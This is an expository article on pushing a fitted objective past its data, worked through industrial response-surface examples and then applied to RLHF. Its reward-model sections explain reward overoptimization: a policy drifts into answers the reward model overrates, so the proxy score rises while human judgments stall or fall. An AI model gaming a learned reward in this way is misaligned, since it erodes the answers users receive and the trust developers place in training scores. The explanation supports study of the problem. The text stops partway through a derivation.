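# Optimizing a Learned Objective Beyond the Data It Was Fitted To

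## What does it mean to optimize a learned objective, and where does its data end?

A learned objective is a formula or neural network that someone fits to data and then tries to maximize. People use one when what they care about is slow or expensive to measure. Every trial run of a chemical plant uses up material and time, and no company can have a person judge every answer its chatbot might give. So they measure a sample, fit a function to it, and search for the function's highest value. But the function also has values far from any measurement, and the search can end up there. Industrial statisticians have worked on this problem since 1951, when George Box and K. B. Wilson published a method for finding the best operating conditions of a process by experiment, which grew into the field called response surface methodology. Developers of language models ran into the same problem decades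 later, when they began training models against networks that score answers.

### Nine runs of a chemical process

The factory case is small enough to check by hand. In NIST's *Single response*, a worked example from the statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a chemical process runs at 200 °C for 200 minutes and an engineer wants to raise its yield. Safety limits allow temperatures from 50 to 250 °C and times from 150 to 500 minutes. The engineer makes nine runs, four of them at the corners of a rectangle around the current settings:

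| | 150 minutes | 250 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 170 °C | 32.79% | 48.94% |
| 230 °C | 24.07% | 52.49% |

The other five runs all repeat the current settings, so the spread in their yields, from 29.68% to 48.29%, is noise.

Temperature and time are the factors, and the yield is the response. The response surface is the true, unknown relation between the factors and the response. The experimental design is the plan that fixes in advance which settings to run. NIST's *Process Improvement*, the handbook chapter that defines these terms, describes the purpose of a design as getting the most information from a given amount of experimental effort. The sampled region is the rectangle from 170 to 230 °C and from 150 to 250 minutes, which covers less than a tenth of the area that the safety limits allow.

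Before fitting anything, the engineer codes the factors so that the low level of each becomes −1 and the high level +1:

x = (X − midpoint of the range) / (half the range)

Here x₁ = (temperature − 200)/30 and x₂ = (time − 200)/50. This coding puts degrees and minutes on the same scale. A setting with a coordinate of 5 is five times as far from the centre along that axis as the runs reached.

The simplest model is a first-order polynomial, ŷ = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, which is a tilted plane. Least squares picks the coefficients that make the sum of the squared gaps between measured and predicted yields as small as possible. In a balanced design like this one, that comes down to averages. The two runs at 250 minutes average 50.7%, the two at 150 minutes average 28.4%, and half the difference is the slope for time, 11.14. The same sum for temperature gives −1.29, and the intercept is the mean of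 all nine yields:

ŷ = 40.64 − 1.29x₁ + 11.14x₂

The fitted surface is a plane, so it has no peak. The textbook chapter *Steepest Ascent and Ridge Analysis* points out that without a constraint its maximum lies at infinity. In the NIST example, only the safety limits would stop the search for a maximum, at the coolest and longest reaction they permit, which is 50 °C for 500 minutes, or (−5, 6) in coded units. The predicted yield there is 114%.

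The prediction is impossible because no process yields more than 100%, even though the arithmetic is correct and the plane is a fair summary of the nine runs. The noise also gives the temperature slope a standard error of about 3.4, more than twice the slope itself, so the data barely indicate whether heat raises or lowers the yield. Maximizing the plane still pushes temperature to the end of its range.

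The engineer in the example does nothing so rash. After moving in steps along the direction in which the plane rises fastest (steepest ascent), the engineer designs a new experiment around 189.5 °C and 350 minutes. There the surface bends, and the engineer switches to a second-order polynomial, which adds the squares of the factors and their product:

ŷ = 72.0 − 11.78x₁ + 0.74x₂ − 7.25x₁² − 7.55x₂² − 4.85x₁x₂

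The coded variables are now centred on the new settings. This surface does have a peak inside the region of the new runs. The later part of NIST's *Single response* places it at about 162 °C and 367 minutes, with a predicted yield of 77.59%. A confirmation run, which is a new measurement at the predicted best settings, gives 76.5%. The close agreement is partly luck, because repeated runs in the second experiment still have a standard deviation of six or seven points.

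At 50 °C and 500 minutes, however, the second formula gives −28%, while the first gives 114%. Both were properly fitted to runs of the same process, but no run constrains them at these settings, so each prediction depends on the shape of its formula.

Extrapolation, which is prediction outside the sampled region, sometimes works, but a model's fit inside that region isn't enough to tell when. ETH Zurich's lecture slides *Response Surface Designs* describe a similar process in which a plane accounts for 99.9% of the variation among the four corner runs, though it has three coefficients for those four runs. At 55 minutes and 163.4 °C, four times as far out in time as the runs went, the plane predicts a yield of 44.1%, but the measured yield is 67.1%. NIST's first plane accounts for only 65% of the variation in its data, yet it predicts 79.6% at the settings of the confirmation run, about three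 points too high.

### A score for answers

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, takes its running example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on answers from several language models. Someone asks a chatbot whether it knows who the South African president is. One model answers Jacob Zuma. Another names Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and suggests checking, since political positions change. A person prefers the second answer.

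Developers can train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, on many thousands of such choices. Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (RLHF) describes the basic procedure in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimize the language model against the reward model's scores. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that also includes instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Those tasks don't need a learned score, but style, tone and helpfulness do.

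The person in the example never gave either answer a score, only a preference. The Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, supplies the missing link between scores and choices. If two responses A and B to the same prompt have scores r_A and r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of one point means that a judge picks A about 73% of the time, and a lead of two points about 88%. To fit the reward model, developers adjust its parameters to minimize the average of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all the labelled pairs. This loss does the job that least squares did for the yields.

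The network itself usually starts as a language model. Developers remove its output layer and attach a small component that converts its last internal state into a single score. That internal state is a list of numbers, φ(x, y), representing the prompt x and response y together. Liu and colleagues write the simplest reward model as a weighted sum of those numbers, r = η·φ(x, y), and show that fitting it is logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features. So a linear reward model on fixed features is a relative of the engineer's plane, with 4,096 factors for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model where the engineer had two. (In practice training usually adjusts the features as well as the weights, which makes the resemblance weaker.)

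### Maximizing the score

A policy is a language model regarded as a rule that gives each possible response y to a prompt x a probability, π(y|x). Optimization starts from a reference policy, π_ref, usually the instruction-tuned model. If developers asked only for the highest average score, the ideal policy would put all its probability on whichever response the reward model scored highest, however strange. That response is the counterpart of 50 °C for 500 minutes. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

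maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the responses that the new policy produces. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the new one assigns more probability to responses that the reference policy rarely produces. The constant β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

This problem has an exact solution:

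π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, solve the formula for the reward, which gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z, and substitute that into the objective. For each prompt the objective becomes β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π. The second can never be positive, and it reaches zero only when π = π*.

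A small β makes this formula very sensitive to differences in reward. Suppose the reference policy gives a dull answer 99% of the time and an odd one 1% of the time, and the reward model scores the odd one a single point higher. With β = 0.5, the odd answer's share rises to about 7%. With β = 0.1, it rises above 99%. If the one-point lead was a mistake, the policy now gives the odd answer almost every time because of an error in the reward model. Overrating a response by δ multiplies its odds against a correctly scored one by exp(δ/β). The formula rules out only responses to which the reference policy gives zero probability, and language models give some probability to nearly any text.

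Summing the formula over all possible texts is infeasible, so developers approximate the solution with reinforcement learning algorithms. Liu and colleagues describe Proximal Policy Optimization as one of the most widely adopted. A simpler method, best-of-n, requires no further training. It draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score. The larger n is, the higher the selected response tends to score. A single draw has a 1% chance of being among the top-scoring 1% of the reference policy's responses, while the best of 100 draws has about a 63% chance.

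### How far the two cases match

Each term in the engineer's vocabulary has a rough counterpart in the other:

| Industrial experiment | Language-model training |
|---|---|
| Factors (temperature, time) | Text of the prompt and response |
| Design points | Labelled responses |
| Measured yield | A judge's choice between two responses |
| Fitted polynomial | Reward model |
| Current operating settings | Reference policy |
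| New process setting | Optimized policy |
| Limit on distance from the design centre | KL penalty |
| Confirmation run | Fresh human judgment |

In the last row, the score being optimized is called the proxy reward, and the better measure used to check it, from people or a stronger model, is called the gold reward. When the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward stalls or falls, researchers call this overoptimization.

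The match is loosest where the data come from comparisons, because comparisons determine only differences between scores. Adding ten points to every score leaves the Bradley–Terry probabilities unchanged. It also leaves the optimized policy unchanged, because the extra points cancel in Z(x). A yield can't exceed 100%, so an engineer who reads 114% knows something is wrong. A reward model's scale has no such limit, so a reward of 114 could be ordinary, and a bad extrapolation can't be recognized from the score alone.

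A policy is also harder to test than a process setting. The engineer chooses one temperature and one time, and a run at those settings tests the choice directly. A policy assigns probabilities to a vast number of possible responses to every prompt it may receive. A judge can see only a sample of them, and the average may improve while some rare response gets much worse. Liu and colleagues describe human judgments as noisy, and also as subjective and varying from one annotator to another, a complication the yield data lack.

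Text also lacks the axes that temperature and time provide, which let us draw the sampled rectangle and see that 50 °C lies outside it. There is no setting halfway between the Zuma answer and the Ramaphosa answer, and no obvious unit for how far a third answer is from both. The features φ provide thousands of coordinates, but a network learns them in training, and two reward models can place the same pair of responses at quite different distances.

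The KL penalty avoids the problem of the missing axes by measuring how far the new policy is from a reference policy, but the labelled responses may be unlike the reference policy's. If the judges compared responses drawn from the reference policy, staying near it keeps the new policy's responses roughly similar to the labelled ones. PRISM's responses, however, came from several models. If a developer fits a reward model to such data and starts from some other model, the new policy can keep the KL divergence small and still produce responses unlike any that a judge compared.

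## How do industrial experimenters move beyond the region they have tested?

Industrial experimenters move a short way, measure the result, and start a new experiment before going much further. The engineer in NIST's example raised the yield from about 41% to about 77% this way. Box and Wilson developed the routine at ICI, a British chemical company where a more ambitious kind of experiment had already failed.

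When Box joined ICI in 1948 and suggested that statistically designed experiments could improve its processes, the chemists and engineers replied that they had tried that and it didn't work. Box (1999), in *Statistics as a Catalyst to Learning by Scientific Method Part II*, recalls that they had tried "one shot" factorial experiments, which test every combination of the factors at several levels across the whole range thought relevant. Six factors at five levels each require 15,625 runs. ICI's staff planned all the runs at the start, when they knew least about the process. They began a few of these experiments but soon gave up, because after a handful of runs they could already see that the temperatures and pressures ought to be much higher, or that some factors hardly mattered and others were missing.

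Statisticians had developed factorial designs for agriculture, where a trial takes a season. A chemical run gives its result within days or even hours, so experimenters can use a few runs to choose the next few. Box and Wilson built their method on this faster feedback. Their paper, *On the Experimental Attainment of Optimum Conditions* (1951), recommends it for fields "where experimentation is sequential and the error fairly small". If the error is large, a few runs aren't enough to tell which way to go.

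No strategy for exploring an unknown surface works well on every surface. *Integration of Techniques in Process Development* (Box, 1991), a conference talk from the 1950s that Box later republished, proposes a game in which you choose the strategy and he chooses the surface. He would answer a grid with a flat plane that has a single point sticking out, and steepest ascent (climbing in the steepest direction) with a surface that has many bumps. Box and Wilson assumed that real processes are smoother than that. By Taylor's theorem, a smooth surface is nearly a plane close enough to any point, so a plane fitted to a small region can show which direction is uphill even if it is useless as a map of the whole range. *A Comparison of Maximum-Seeking Methods*, an early set of trials on two-factor problems, supported this assumption. Methods that used earlier runs to choose each new one did better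 than methods that fixed all the runs in advance, and steepest ascent did better than changing one factor at a time.

### Steepest ascent

The experimenter starts by running a small design around the current settings and fitting a plane, ŷ = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b_k x_k, in coded units. Next comes the direction. Among all points at a distance r from the centre of the design, the one with the highest prediction has the coordinates

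x_j = r · b_j / √(b₁² + … + b_k²)

Experimenters find the path of steepest ascent by maximizing b₁x₁ + … + b_k x_k − λ(x₁² + … + x_k² − r²), where the b_j are the fitted linear coefficients and r is the distance from the centre of the design. Setting the derivative for each factor to zero gives b_j = 2λx_j, so each coordinate is proportional to its coefficient. As r grows, these points trace a straight line out from the centre. The experimenter picks a convenient step for one factor, moves the others in proportion, and makes test runs along the line until the results stop improving. The best point found becomes the centre of a new design.

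*Steepest Ascent and Ridge Analysis* works through a case from chip manufacture. Plasma etching directs a fast stream of plasma at a sample, and the engineers wanted to raise the etch rate to about 1,000 ångströms per minute. They varied the gap between two electrodes (1.2 or 1.6 cm) and the power (275 or 325 watts). The four corner runs gave rates from 670 to 890, and four runs at the centre gave 720 to 780. The fitted plane is

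ŷ = 758.75 − 66.25x₁ + 43.75x₂

where x₁ is the coded gap and x₂ the coded power. For each unit by which the gap shrinks, then, the power should rise by 43.75/66.25 = 0.66 units. In physical terms, a step is 0.2 cm less gap and 16.5 watts more power. The engineers took three steps:

| Step | Gap (cm) | Power (W) | Predicted rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 316.5 | 853.9 | 845 |
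| 2 | 1.0 | 333.0 | 949.0 | 950 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 349.5 | 1044.1 | 1040 |

The first step only reaches the edge of the sampled region, and its result is lower than the 890 that one corner run had already achieved. This step serves as a confirmation run before anyone relies on the plane further out. The third step is two and a half times as far from the centre as the corner runs, and the prediction is still within half a percent of the measured result.

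The textbook nevertheless advises against simply carrying on. Once experimenters are well outside the original region, they usually run a new design around the best point so far and correct the direction. The same example shows why. The textbook first fitted a model that also contained the product x₁x₂, with a coefficient of −13.75 and a standard error of 12.17, and dropped the term because the data couldn't distinguish it from zero. Inside the rectangle, that term changes a prediction by at most 14, but at the third step it would have added 82, for a predicted rate of 1,126. The eight original runs gave no strong reason to prefer either formula, and the engineers learned which was more accurate by running the process at that step.

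The path also depends on how the experimenter scales the factors before seeing any data. If the engineers had coded power so that one unit meant 50 watts instead of 25, the same measurements would have produced a path that adds 66 watts for every 0.2 cm, four times as many as on the original path. Box and Wilson knew this, and in Box's account, the steepest direction is best only given the experimenter's current idea of which changes in the factors are comparable. The experimenter should revise that idea, like everything else, as results come in.

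### How far to trust the direction

The coefficients come from noisy runs, so another set of runs would give a somewhat different path. NIST gives the formula for a confidence cone, the set of directions that are compatible with the data. A direction x belongs to the cone if it points uphill on the fitted plane and satisfies

Σb_i² − (Σb_i x_i)² / Σx_i² ≤ (k − 1) · s_b² · F

where k is the number of factors, s_b is the standard error of a coefficient (the same for each slope in these designs), and F is the critical value of the F distribution for the chosen confidence level, with k − 1 degrees of freedom and those of the error estimate. The formula is less forbidding than it looks. If θ is the angle between x and the estimated path, the left side equals Σb_i² · sin²θ. The edge of the cone is therefore at

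sin θ = √((k − 1) · s_b² · F / Σb_i²)

so the cone is narrow when the slopes are large compared with their standard errors. The textbook's example has slopes of 3 and −1.5, s_b² = 0.25 and four degrees of freedom for error. At 95% confidence F is 7.71, which makes sin θ = √(0.25 × 7.71 / 11.25) = 0.41 and θ about 24 degrees. The eight etching runs happen to give almost exactly the same angle.

NIST's yield data give a cone of 52 degrees. For every extra 50 minutes, one path within that cone raises the temperature by about 30 °C and another lowers it by about 50 °C. NIST concludes that the engineer shouldn't take a large step.

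An error in direction often slows the climb less than one might expect, though. On a true plane, a path at an angle θ to the steepest one still climbs at cos θ of the best possible rate, which is 91% at the edge of a 24-degree cone and 61% at the edge of the 52-degree one. Box had little patience with demands for statistical significance at this stage of an investigation. He asked why you wouldn't go and look if there were a 50% chance of a crock of gold behind the next tree. That attitude makes sense when a mistaken step wastes only one run.

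The cone concerns only direction, and experimenters usually choose the length of the step by intuition. *Response Surface Methodology's Steepest Ascent and Step Size Revisited* (Kleijnen, den Hertog and Angün, 2002) proposes calculating it. The method chooses the point with the highest lower confidence limit (the prediction minus a multiple of its standard error) rather than the highest prediction. It also adjusts the direction for the uncertainty of each slope, so that the direction no longer depends on the units of measurement. In the paper's simulations, the adjusted direction was generally better than the ordinary one.

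The method worked less well for choosing the step length. When the slopes were weak compared with the noise, it stayed inside the tested region, as it should. When they were strong, the lower limit often kept rising indefinitely, so the method gave no finite step. NIST's data have the same problem at 95% confidence, even with their wide cone. Each further unit along the path adds 11.2 points to the predicted yield, while the growing uncertainty subtracts only about 7. The limit accounts for variance error but assumes the surface is a plane, so it ignores the curvature that will eventually stop the yield from rising.

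### Looking for the bend

The runs at the centre of a design help to detect that bend, because on a plane the response at the centre equals the average of the corners. NIST's corner runs average 39.6% and its centre runs 41.5%. In the etching data, the corner runs average 766 and the centre runs 751. Both differences are well within the noise, which the experimenter can estimate from the spread of the repeated centre runs. Statisticians call that spread pure error, because no choice of formula could explain why two runs at identical settings differ.

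A lack-of-fit test extends the idea by dividing the model's errors into pure error and the gaps between the fitted values and the average result at each setting. It then checks whether those gaps are larger than pure error would produce. In NIST's analysis, the p-value is 0.71 for curvature and 0.46 for a missing product term, so neither test gives a reason to reject the planar model.

They aren't strong reasons to believe in it either. NIST's repeated runs have a standard deviation of 7.5 points, and there are so few of them that the centre and corner averages would have to differ by about 14 points for the curvature test to reach the 5% level. The difference between the two averages measures the sum of the curvatures, so the test would also miss a surface that bends upward along one axis and equally downward along another. A test on runs inside the region can only find a bend that is already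 visible there.

If curvature shows up, two levels per factor are too few to tell which factor causes it. Myers, Khuri and Carter (1986), in *Response Surface Methodology*, describe the usual remedy, the central composite design. The experimenter keeps the corner and centre runs and adds two runs on the axis of each factor, one on either side of the centre. The combined runs are enough to fit a second-order polynomial. Because the early runs are reused, the experimenter can wait to commit to the larger experiment until the smaller one shows that it is needed.

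Even a statistically significant polynomial may be too rough to interpret. Box and his colleague John Wetz proposed in 1973 that the F statistic, which compares the variation the model explains with the residual variation, should be at least four times the value needed for significance. Stat-Ease's *Adequate Precision*, a help page for experimental-design software, explains the stricter threshold by noting that significance alone doesn't guarantee that a model is useful for prediction.

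The rule applies to the region the design covers. The etching plane narrowly fails it, with an F of 20.2 that is 3.5 times the critical value of 5.8, yet its predictions held up far outside the region. ETH Zurich's plane fitted its corner runs almost perfectly but was 23 points off outside them. To check predictions beyond the data, Box and Wilson made additional runs at the settings where the fitted surface looked interesting and, where appropriate, refitted the surface with them.

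### When to stop climbing

Experimenters are usually advised to follow the path until the response stops improving, but noise in the runs makes that point hard to identify. Suppose each step truly adds 11 points of yield and single runs have a standard deviation of 7.5, roughly as in NIST's process. About one step in seven will then show a drop even though the true yield rose. Smaller steps make these false drops more common.

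Experimenters following a path of steepest ascent have stopped at the first drop in the response, after two drops in a row, or after three. *Stopping rules for steepest ascent in experimental optimization* (1997) compared these habits in simulated searches. Stopping after one or two drops missed the location of the maximum even with little noise and strong curvature. Stopping after three found it reliably but used considerably more runs. Two formal rules performed better than any of these habits.

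One stopping rule, by Raymond Myers and André Khuri, ends the search only when the result drops far enough from one step to the next. *A Study of Stopping Rules in the Steepest Ascent Methodology* (García-Nava, Rodríguez-Picón and colleagues, 2022) gives the threshold as σ√2 · Φ⁻¹(1/(2κ)), where σ is the standard deviation of a single run, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and κ is the experimenter's guess at the number of steps to the top. With κ = 10, the drop must exceed 2.3σ, or about 17 points in NIST's process. The rule therefore requires experimenters to guess how far away the top is before they have found it, and because it compares neighbouring runs, it may miss a long, gentle decline.

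The other rule, by Enrique del Castillo, fits a parabola to the results along the path, updates it after each run, and stops when the estimated slope is clearly negative. *An Enhanced Recursive Stopping Rule for Steepest Ascent Searches* (2004) found that this rule stops too early when the true response isn't a parabola. A modified version, which fits only the most recent runs, did better under most of the simulated conditions. When García-Nava and colleagues tried all three formal rules on two simulated processes, the rules gave similar answers where the response followed a regular formula but different ones where it was erratic. In its flow chart for the procedure, NIST warns against automating it so far that the experimenter has no say.

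### Two paths and a saddle

Box and Liu (1998), in *Product Design with Response Surface Methods*, carried out a complete search of this kind on paper helicopters, which spin as they fall, looking for designs that would stay in the air longer. They dropped each helicopter from a ceiling 102 inches high and timed it with a stopwatch.

They began with eight factors, among them the dimensions of the wings and body, the weight of the paper and the presence of a paper clip. A fraction of the full factorial design, sixteen helicopters with four drops each, was enough to show which factors mattered. The average flight lasted 223 centiseconds. Longer wings helped, and so did a shorter, narrower body. The paper clip made flights more consistent but shorter, so they left it off. The fitted plane was

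ŷ = 223 + 28x₂ − 13x₃ − 8x₄

for wing length, body length and body width. Box and Liu built five helicopters along the path of steepest ascent and dropped each of them ten times. The third averaged 347 centiseconds. The fourth and fifth flew for less time and varied more from drop to drop, although the plane predicted longer flights for both.

For the next experiment, Box and Liu took an engineer's suggestion and changed the factors, describing the wing by its area and its ratio of length to width. They ran a new sixteen-run design around the best helicopter so far, and this time wing area and body length had the large effects. The best design on the second path had an average flight time of about 370 centiseconds. They later discovered that they had accidentally switched some of the runs and followed the wrong path, changing the two factors in the ratio 8 to 11 instead of 8 to 17. That is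 an error of about 11 degrees, which on a flat response surface reduces the rate of increase by 2%. They doubted that it had made much difference.

A third factorial design, centred on the new best point, showed interactions nearly as large as some of the main effects, which suggested that a plane no longer approximated the response adequately. Box and Liu added axial and centre runs, for thirty runs in all, and fitted a second-order polynomial with fifteen coefficients. Its F statistic was 8.6 times the critical value, well above the Box–Wetz standard, though they found weak evidence of lack of fit.

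They expected to find a peak. To check, they used canonical analysis, which moves the origin to the point where the fitted surface is level and rotates the axes until the product terms disappear:

ŷ = ŷ_s + λ₁X₁² + λ₂X₂² + λ₃X₃² + λ₄X₄²

At a peak all four λs are negative. One of theirs was +3.24, with a standard error of about 0.61. The surface was a saddle, and flight times should rise in both directions along that one axis. One direction led to helicopters with wider, shorter wings and longer, narrower bodies. The other led to the opposite. (Ridge analysis, which finds the best prediction at each distance from the centre, gave almost the same designs.)

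Box and Liu built helicopters in both directions along the axis, and mean flight times passed 400 centiseconds each way. The polynomial had correctly predicted that flight times would rise in both directions, which nobody had guessed. But a positive λ means that predictions along the axis rise without limit, whereas the measured times reached a maximum on each side and then fell. The standard deviation also rose sharply at the extremes as the helicopters became unstable, which the fitted surface could not predict because it described only average flight time.

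Gains became harder to achieve as the experiment went on. The first 21 runs added 124 centiseconds, the next 21 added 23, and the last improvement took more than forty runs. Box later pointed out that a real product would have several responses to balance, and that engineers who understood the physics could have shortened the search.

### Experimenting on a running plant

A factory can't always stop production to try settings that may spoil a batch. *Evolutionary Operation* (Box, 1957) proposed a method that plant staff could run during normal production, on the principle that a process should yield both a product and information about how to improve it. The staff make planned changes around the current settings, small enough that the output remains saleable, and repeat the same cycle of settings many times. When one setting is clearly better on average, they make it the new centre.

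Small changes have small effects, so the staff need many repetitions to see them. If single runs have a standard deviation of 7.5 points, a difference of 2 points between two settings takes about 110 runs at each to reach twice its standard error. That many runs would be impractical in a laboratory, but a plant is making the product anyway, so the main drawback is the wait. Bender, Douglass and Kramer, in *Evolutionary operations*, recommend studying only one or two variables at a time and posting the results on an information board in the plant. The process moves slowly but never goes far from settings that people have already measured.

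### A region with legal force

In drug manufacturing, the boundary of the tested region has a regulatory meaning. ICH Q8, a guideline from the body through which drug regulators and manufacturers agree on technical standards, defines a "design space" as the combinations of materials and process settings that a company has shown to "provide assurance of quality". According to the glossary entry, which Process Development Forum reproduces, the company proposes the space and the regulator assesses it. Once the space is approved, only moving outside it counts as a change to the process, and that would normally start a formal approval procedure.

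A design space can be as simple as a rectangle. In an example from the European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline Q12 on technical and regulatory considerations*, a powder blender may run at 10 to 20 revolutions per minute for 15 to 25 minutes. Outsourcing-Pharma's *FDA updates ICH Q&A to clarify design space requirements* (2011) quotes the US regulator's position that full-scale qualification batches needn't run at the outer limits, because development studies should already have explored the space well enough.

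Standard software draws the boundary by fitting a response surface to each quality measure and marking the settings at which every predicted mean meets its specification. In Pharma Manufacturing's *What Your ICH Q8 Design Space Needs* (2010), the statistician John Peterson argues that this is wrong because patients receive individual batches, which vary around the mean. At a setting where one predicted mean is exactly on its limit, about half the batches will fail. If the predicted means of two independent measures are both on their limits, only about a quarter will pass. Lief (2009), in *The ICH Q8 Definition of Design Space*, compared approaches and also concluded that design spaces drawn this way are too large.

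Peterson's alternative is to calculate, for each setting x,

P(x) = the probability that the next batch meets every specification at once

and to admit only settings where P(x) exceeds a chosen level. The calculation is Bayesian. It averages over the values of the model's coefficients that the data leave plausible, adds the ordinary variation between batches, and keeps track of how the quality measures vary together. Peterson applied it to an early study of a drug ingredient with four factors (temperature, pressure, catalyst loading and reaction time) and four specifications for purity and contaminants. Even the best settings had only about a 60 to 70% chance of meeting all four. A later analysis of the same data indicated that a larger experiment, together with a 30% cut in process variation, could raise that to 95% or more.

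The probability still comes from the fitted model, and Peterson cautions that the predictive distribution depends on modelling assumptions that only approximate the real process. More runs narrow the uncertainty about the coefficients, but P(x) can still be high at settings where batches fail if the polynomial has the wrong shape near the edge of the space.

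## How fast does a fitted surface lose accuracy outside its data?

Far from the data, the standard error of a polynomial's prediction grows roughly as the distance raised to the polynomial's degree. Doubling the distance doubles the standard error of a plane and multiplies that of a quartic by about sixteen. The standard error includes the error from noisy measurements, but not the error that builds up if the true surface has a different shape from the fitted formula. Box and Draper (1959) called these variance error and bias error in *A Basis for the Selection of a Response Surface Design*.

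### Variance error

Suppose an experimenter makes N runs with a single factor, half of them at x = −1 and half at x = +1, and fits the line ŷ = b₀ + b₁x. Each run has an independent error with standard deviation σ. The intercept b₀ is the mean of all the results, so its variance is σ²/N. The slope b₁ is half the difference between the averages at the two ends. Each of those averages has variance 2σ²/N, their difference has 4σ²/N, and half the difference has σ²/N again. In this design the errors of the intercept and slope are uncorrelated, so the variance of a prediction at x is

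Var ŷ(x) = σ²/N + x²σ²/N = σ²(1 + x²)/N

An error in the intercept shifts the whole line up or down. An error in the slope tilts the line about its centre, so the resulting error grows with distance from the centre. The line's standard error at the edge of the data is 1.4 times what it is in the middle, and at x = 5 it is 5.1 times.

The general formula has the same origin. Let X be the matrix with one row per run, containing the terms of the model at that run's settings, and let x be the same list of terms at the point of interest, such as (1, x, x²) for a quadratic. The least-squares coefficients b = (X'X)⁻¹X'y have the covariance matrix σ²(X'X)⁻¹, and the prediction is x'b, so

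Var ŷ(x) = σ² · x'(X'X)⁻¹x

The factor after σ² is the leverage, which also serves as a test of whether a point lies outside the data. It depends only on the settings, so an experimenter can calculate it before the first run. For a plane fitted to a balanced two-level design with centre runs, it equals 1/N + r²/F, where F is the number of corner runs and r is the distance from the centre in coded units. NIST calls a design rotatable when the variance depends on the distance but not the direction, as it does here.

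In NIST's yield example, with nine runs and a standard deviation of 7.5 points, the standard error rises from 2.5 points at the centre to about 29 points at 50 °C and 500 minutes. The impossible prediction of 114% was less than half a standard error above 100%, the highest possible yield. In the etching example, the measured rate at the third step was only 4 ångströms per minute from the prediction, but the standard error there was about 46, so the engineers could not have counted on the prediction being that close.

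### The best that any design can do

People sometimes need predictions for conditions they can't test. Wiens and Xu (2008), in *Robust designs for one-point extrapolation*, give the example of accelerated life testing, in which a manufacturer tests a product under unusual stress and extrapolates to the milder conditions of normal use. In one of their datasets, the tests on a type of insulation ran at about 190 to 260 °C, and the prediction was for 180 °C.

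In 1964 Paul Hoel and A. Levine worked out where to put the runs for such a prediction. Suppose that the response is exactly a polynomial of degree n, that the experimenter can make N runs anywhere between −1 and +1, and that the point of interest z lies outside. The smallest variance that an unbiased linear prediction at z can have is

σ² · T_n(z)² / N

where T_n is the Chebyshev polynomial of degree n. The first four are x, 2x² − 1, 4x³ − 3x and 8x⁴ − 8x² + 1. Between −1 and +1 each of them stays between −1 and +1, touching those limits n + 1 times. Outside, they climb steeply:

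| Degree n | T_n(1.1)² | T_n(1.5)² | T_n(2)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 2.25 | 4 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 12.25 | 49 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 81 | 676 |
| 4 | 9.2 | 552 | 9,409 |

The average of N runs at z itself would have variance σ²/N, so each entry is the number of optimally placed runs inside the interval needed to match one run at z. For a quartic at z = 2, that number is 9,409. Just outside the data, the numbers are tolerable. The insulation's 180 °C is at z = 1.34, where the number is 1.8 for a line and 6.7 for a quadratic.

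Broniatowski and Celant (2014), in *Some overview on unbiased interpolation and extrapolation designs*, derive the design in two steps. The values of a degree-n polynomial at n + 1 points determine its value everywhere, through f(z) = Σ l_i(z)·f(x_i), where the weights l_i(z) depend only on z and the positions of the points. If the experimenter estimates each f(x_i) by the average of n_i runs, the prediction has variance σ² Σ l_i(z)²/n_i. The first step fixes the points and divides the N runs among them. This variance is smallest when the runs are in proportion to |l_i(z)|, which makes it σ²(Σ|l_i(z)|)²/N. The second step chooses the points that minimize Σ|l_i(z)|. These are cos(kπ/n) for k = 0 to n, where T_n equals ±1, and they make the sum equal to |T_n(z)|.

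For a quadratic the points are −1, 0 and +1. With z = 2, the parabola through the three averages predicts

ŷ(2) = ȳ(−1) − 3ȳ(0) + 3ȳ(1)

so the runs should be in the proportions 1:3:3. Seven runs give a variance of σ²(1 + 9/3 + 9/3) = 7σ², which is 49σ²/7, as the theorem requires. Dividing the runs equally among the three points would give 57σ²/N instead of 49σ²/N, a modest loss. Replacing the quadratic with a cubic costs far more than any such misallocation.

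Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1965), in *On a Theorem of Hoel and Levine on Extrapolation Designs*, extended the result to Chebyshev systems. These are families of functions in which a combination of n + 1 members, like a polynomial of degree n, can cross zero at most n times. Their proof used game theory, and Hoel (1966) found a simpler one in *A Simple Solution for Optimal Chebyshev Regression Extrapolation*.

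### Curves that agree on the data

Suppose the true response is flat at 50, but the three averages in the quadratic example come out as 51, 49 and 51. The prediction at z = 2 is then 51 − 147 + 153 = 57, so errors of one point in the data lead to an error of seven points at z = 2. The error in the fitted curve is 2z² − 1, which equals +1, −1 and +1 at the three tested values of z and 7 at z = 2.

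Bos, Levenberg and Ortega-Cerdà (2021) proved in *Optimal Polynomial Prediction Measures and Extremal Polynomial Growth* that the smallest possible variance of a prediction at z is σ²/N times the square of the largest value that a polynomial of degree n can reach at z while staying between −1 and +1 throughout the region where runs are possible. The result holds for any number of factors and any closed, bounded region.

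Their proof starts from another way of writing the variance. For a given design, N·Var ŷ(z)/σ² equals the maximum, over all polynomials p of degree n, of

p(z)² / (average of p² over the runs)

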